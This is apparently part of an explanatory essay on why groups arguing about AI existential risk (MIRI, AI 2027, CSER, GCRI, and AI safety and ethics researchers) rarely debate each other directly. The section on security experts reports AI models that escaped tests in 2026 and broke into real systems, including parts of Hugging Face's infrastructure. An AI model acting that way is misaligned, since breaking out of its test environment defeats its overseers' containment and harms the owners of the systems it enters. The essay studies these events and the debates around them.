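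### Why near-term agreement delays an answer

An event helps decide between two theories only if they give it different probabilities. If both teams gave AI an 80 percent chance of mastering today's benchmarks by 2028, seeing it happen would be no reason to trust one team more than the other. The teams agreed that the years before strong AGI would bring high test scores, unreliable products and gradual adoption, so most of what people can observe in those years will fit both views.

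The AI 2027 authors expect clear evidence when AI automates AI research. They think outsiders may see little of this, and superintelligence could follow within about a year, leaving little time to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a clear test even then. They have argued that people might not know whether someone had built AGI even after the fact, and their claim that AI will affect society slowly would take decades to confirm.

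The November forecast makes the difference between the two teams sharper than it was in 2025, but it tests them unequally. If 2027 ends without an AI that can replace human AI researchers, the AI 2027 authors will have been seriously wrong about timing. Their basic account could still be right, since in 2025 they expected self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. If such an AI does arrive, Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that its effects will be slow, though they have said that self-improvement would make it more likely that they are wrong.

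## Which groups have not debated each other in print, and why?

MIRI and the AI 2027 team have argued at length with people who reject their conclusions. Many other groups have only criticised each other without debating directly, and some pairs may not have done even that. The widest gap is between AI safety researchers, who worry about future AI catastrophes, and AI ethics researchers, who study harms that AI already causes, such as biased automated decisions.

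The table gives the strongest exchange found for each pair of groups, but the search was uneven. For GCRI it covered the titles on Seth Baum's publication list, and for AI ethics it relied mainly on two large studies of academic papers. It did not cover everything MIRI, CSER or Redwood Research has published, so an exchange could exist on a blog, podcast or forum even where the table shows none.

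| Groups | Strongest exchange found | Type |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology | Article of November 2025, after earlier criticism and replies | Joint article |
| MIRI and alignment researchers such as Christiano, Ngo and Shah | Chat logs from 2021 | Transcript |
| MIRI and Carlsmith | Soares's 2021 review, with Carlsmith's answers | Point-by-point reply |
| MIRI and Forethought | MacAskill's criticism of MIRI's 2025 book, and Bensinger's answer | Reply |
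| AI safety researchers and sceptical forecasters | Eight weeks of organised discussion in 2023 | Report on a private exchange |
| CSER and GCRI | Three journal articles in 2020, about methods | Reply and rejoinder |
| Bengio and Tegmark against LeCun and Mitchell | Munk Debate, 2023 | Recorded debate |
| MIRI and Redwood Research | Shlegeris's comments on MIRI's book | One-sided criticism |
| MIRI and Mechanize | The Mechanize founders' essay on MIRI's book | One-sided criticism |
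| AI safety and AI ethics | Criticism from both sides, and a few papers that combine their concerns | Mostly one-sided criticism |
| AI company staff who warned of extinction, and security experts | Security experts' comments to a journalist, September 2026 | No exchange found |
| MIRI and GCRI | No title on Baum's list is a reply to MIRI | Unchecked beyond that list |
| MIRI and CSER | | Unchecked |

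### CSER and GCRI on how to estimate existential risk

In 2020, researchers from CSER and GCRI discussed in the journal *Futures* how to put a probability on an existential catastrophe. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources on 13 kinds of hazard and compared ten methods, rating each on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results were. Every method scored low on at least one criterion.

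About 45 percent of the sources Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source that discussed AI. Most estimates of AI risk came from averaging survey answers, and in many of the surveys, researchers paid little attention to who took part or how uncertain the participants were. Beard and colleagues praised an earlier survey by Grace's team as an exception.

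Beard and colleagues recommended more structured methods, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. They named AI as one of two areas that most needed such methods. They also warned that discussion can push people towards opposite extremes.

Methods that look more objective had problems too. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

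Baum wrote a reply, which he summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. His first point was that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event has to be to count as one. Beard and colleagues had set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation. With that threshold, the calculation for a single hazard is

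P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(collapse or worse, given the event)

The chance of nuclear war depends on how wars start, while the chance of collapse after one depends on how well the survivors cope. If one person gives war a 20 percent chance and collapse after a war 5 percent, and another gives war 2 percent and collapse 50 percent, both put the overall risk of collapse from nuclear war at 1 percent. But the first person has more reason to work on preventing war, and the second on helping survivors.

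Baum's second point was that the methods that give better results are harder to use, and the ratings by Beard and colleagues mostly support this. The three easiest methods (abstract statistical arguments, simple models and individual opinion) all rated low or very low for handling uncertainty and for usefulness. The three best methods overall were all hard to use. One exception was giving more weight to experts with better records, which was also hard to use but rated poorly.

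Baum argued that people need a number only when it would affect a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor later made a similar point when they argued for policies that make sense even if the risk is negligible. Decision-makers often care more about the analysis behind a number than about the number itself.

The rejoinder, *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), agreed with most of this. It pointed out that "existential catastrophe" can express a judgement about what is bad as well as describe an event. It accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but argued that the field could easily improve on both. One likely example, from the original article, is training that can teach most people in a few hours to judge how uncertain they are. The rejoinder stressed that the right kind of probability claim depends on the context.

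The first article therefore covered AI, but the dispute apparently did not. Baum's summary and the rejoinder's abstract don't mention AI, and both sides discussed how to make estimates rather than whether a particular estimate was too high. The exchange was also friendly. Beard and colleagues had cited Baum and Barrett's work on nuclear war as an example of good practice.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament was close to what Beard and colleagues had asked for, but experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely when it ended. *Extinction of the human species*, a later review, cites Beard and colleagues' article and acknowledges that researchers still often have to rely on experts' judgement when a risk has no precedent.

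### Have CSER and GCRI answered MIRI?

Baum has written a good deal about superintelligence. Baum's *Academic Publications* lists a 2017 model, made with Barrett, of how self-improving AI could lead to catastrophe, and a paper from the same year, with Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, on how to interpret disagreement among experts on superintelligence. It also lists two 2018 papers on misinformation about superintelligence and the political use of scepticism about it.

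None of the titles indicates a reply to MIRI, but a paper can answer MIRI's arguments without naming MIRI in its title. The newest item is from 2024, so we also can't tell from the list whether Baum answered MIRI's 2025 book.

CSER's side is harder to judge. Beard and colleagues cite Yudkowsky on the biases that distort people's judgement of catastrophes, but that citation does not address his argument about AI. Researchers at CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute jointly criticised a leading approach in their own field, arguing that it sorts risks into arbitrary categories and recommends dangerous remedies. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic policymaking, which is a different issue from whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

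In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, CSER co-founder Huw Price (2023) criticised a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed the existential risk from AI. Price agreed with MIRI that the risk should be taken seriously, but the piece didn't test MIRI's much stronger claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### The divide over present-day harms

AI safety and AI ethics researchers clashed publicly in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), other researchers objected that the letter emphasised speculative dangers and ignored harms the industry was already causing.

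Bristow and colleagues list the complaints on each side. Ethics researchers accuse safety researchers of inventing probabilities, coming from a narrow social group, and drawing money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Safety researchers accuse their critics of dismissing catastrophe with insults instead of good arguments, and some compare working only on present harms to rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. Bristow and colleagues stress that many researchers fit neither stereotype.

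The insults reflect a disagreement about facts. Most safety researchers think people will eventually be able to build AI they can't control, while most ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Someone who holds the second view will naturally see money spent on preventing an AI takeover as wasted. The two groups also tend to have different values. Safety researchers try to protect the largest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now.

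Some critics are more sympathetic than the public argument suggests. In July 2023 the AI researchers Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie co-wrote an essay in the magazine *Noema* against making extinction from AI a global priority. They later told an interviewer that they supported research on the risk. They worried that politicians remember only a few points from any discussion, so a warning about extinction would crowd out a warning about biased mortgage decisions. Richards would have accepted a statement that researchers need to consider extinction.

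Richards compared the evidence on AI risk to the evidence on climate change in the 1970s, and would make AI safety a priority if the evidence on AI risk became as good as climate science was around 2000. A safety researcher could reply that people may have to act before the evidence gets that good. They would then disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, which is a narrower disagreement than the one over the open letter.

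#### How much do the two fields engage?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from a wider range of sources. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. It scored 95.4 percent of the papers below 3 on both.

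Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined the two sets of concerns without really discussing the other field's positions, and 59 combined them and discussed those positions too. The remaining 32 discussed the other field mainly to reject its approach, and about 26 of these came from AI ethics. Some argued, for example, that people who fear losing control of AI overestimate how well it works.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show that it is deliberate. A paper on handling noisy data, for example, has no particular reason to discuss this dispute. The scores are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked a sample, they agreed only modestly with the model's scores, and agreement improved after they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores. The broad finding still seems sound, since 75 percent of the ethics papers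 and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

The papers that engage most with the other field are often about whose values an AI should follow. About 31 percent of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged papers. About a fifth of the disengaged papers deal with making AI robust against attack, but none of the most engaged papers do.

Co-authorship shows a similar divide. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Five percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics, so the links depend on a small number of researchers.

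Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword. By that measure, 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects, so the boundary is less sharp than the 83 percent suggests. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of debate, because opponents rarely write papers together.

#### Attempts to bring them together

The two fields now share an organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the fields start with problems they share, such as unreliable benchmarks and AI systems that nobody can explain. They don't think the fields necessarily need to merge, because separate groups can explore different ideas.

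Bristow and colleagues suggest that researchers say openly when they agree with the other side and test disputed claims where they can. One such claim is that attention to extinction distracts from present harms. Researchers could check whether funding for work on bias and news coverage of bias fall when coverage of extinction rises, though other events could affect both.

Richards, Sridhar and Lajoie suggested that both sides could support audits of AI systems, AI whose decisions people can interpret, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Agreement on these measures would be progress on policy, but it wouldn't bring the two sides' estimates of catastrophic risk closer together.

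### The Munk Debate

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark publicly debated Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Tegmark supported the motion. Both sides made serious arguments but often answered different questions.

LeCun said there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark said people had to recognise the threat in order to solve it. These claims are compatible, since a threat can be real and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe if people recognise it and guard against it.

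The speakers also discussed when dangerous AI might arrive, although the motion named no date. On timing, LeCun was closer to the other team, Bengio and Tegmark, than to his teammate Mitchell. He agreed with them that human-level AI might be five to 20 years away, though he thought it would need a different design from today's language models. Mitchell thought that neither language models nor LeCun's design would produce it in the foreseeable future.

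Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation and bias. This could be true even if AI poses an existential threat, so it doesn't count against the motion. The argument also leaves out how likely the threat is, which partly determines how much attention it deserves.

A more basic disagreement is whether LeCun knows how to build human-level AI that stays obedient. LeCun thinks he does, at least in outline. Critics think an AI built to his design would pursue its own aims. If LeCun is right, it is also more plausible that good AIs could stop bad ones, because there would be good AIs to do it. Settling this requires a long technical argument about one design, which is hard to hold on stage in front of a general audience.

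The main disagreement with Mitchell may be about what counts as evidence. Mitchell seemed to want a mathematical model that data had already confirmed. Nobody has such a model for AI takeover, but that doesn't show that the risk is negligible. The debate would probably have been more informative if the motion had been about whether LeCun's design would stay under human control, or what evidence would justify concern, rather than whether AI is an "existential threat".

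### The security experts' response

After Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings in September 2026, Scientific American journalist Peter Hall asked computer-security experts what they thought. Coxon had said that recent break-ins by AI agents helped prompt the decision to speak out. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests.

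In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. Dinaburg thinks better security may be the easier place to start if the immediate problem is agents getting into systems they shouldn't touch. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring, warning that 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way in.

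In July, Anthropic mostly blamed its incidents on how it had run its tests, which had mistakenly left models connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations matter, because either better isolation or models that stopped when they recognised they had reached real systems would have prevented these break-ins.

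Dinaburg didn't dispute Hubinger's estimate. He declined to predict the future and said alignment looked much harder than his own work. Coxon and Hubinger did not respond to Hall's request for comment, so the article presents both views but no exchange between them. The two sides do cooperate on defence. Anthropic, Trail of Bits and HackerOne were among more than 100 organisations that signed an August letter, released by OpenAI, calling for joint action on cybersecurity.

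A direct debate could address whether the security measures that contain today's agents would still contain much more capable ones. Scott Alexander has argued about this in general terms with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (AI as Normal Technology), but network security professionals could say which measures are likely to fail first.

### Why are some debates missing?

The groups publish in different places. AI ethics has its own peer-reviewed conferences, while much safety research appears first as preprints and blog posts. Journals such as *Futures* have a standard process for publishing replies and rejoinders, but MIRI publishes many of its arguments online. Debate is still possible across venues, since the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams also wrote for different audiences and produced a joint article.

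Researchers can also fail to meet because they are not invited to the same events. One critic of the February 2026 summit survey guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The critic also objected that many invitees had read memos by prominent members of the same community before they were polled.

Another critic named five schools of thought outside the summit's main circle: MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AIs and institutions, and Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The critic cared more about whether each school's sharpest opponents of the consensus were there, such as Yudkowsky for MIRI and Dan Hendrycks for academic machine learning. The critic didn't know who had been on the guest list.

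An organiser agreed that the event drew people with similar concerns, but replied that attendees had voted on which memos to highlight and that their views varied widely. Even the critic's longer list leaves out AI ethics. The blogger titotal pointed out that people who work on present-day harms are unlikely to attend a summit on "existential security".

That name shows how vocabulary divides people. Bristow and colleagues note that calling only extinction research "safety" implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people it affects. Some ethics researchers use "existential" for threats to particular communities, so two people arguing about existential risk may mean different things. Unfamiliar terms are also a barrier. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 33 percent of the AI experts had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name.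 But vocabulary can't explain a lack of debate between MIRI and CSER, which share most of these terms.

Researchers may also have reasons to avoid debate. Some ethics researchers think that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and distracting regulators from copyright and privacy, so debating extinction could seem to them like helping those companies. Researchers on both sides say that raising their concerns has hurt their careers. Accusations of bad faith also discourage debate, because few people want to debate someone who has called their field a front for eugenics or a pet issue.

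Worry about their reputations can also keep specialists out of a debate. Beard and colleagues describe a study in which infectious-disease experts discussed whether a natural disease could kill a billion people. The experts gave useful answers after some persuasion, but did not want to be quoted because they thought even discussing the subject could damage their reputations. Something similar may happen with AI, though nobody has measured how often such worries stop a debate.

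Earlier debates also give researchers little reason to expect to change an opponent's mind. Estimates hardly changed in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiments, and Ngo's shift of 15 percent is the clearest result of MIRI's conversations. In a 2018 paper, Baum advised people focused on near-term and long-term AI to look for projects that would benefit both instead of debating each other. That advice makes sense for projects such as audits or better cybersecurity, but anyone who wants to halt the development of superintelligence still has to persuade the people who think the risk is negligible.
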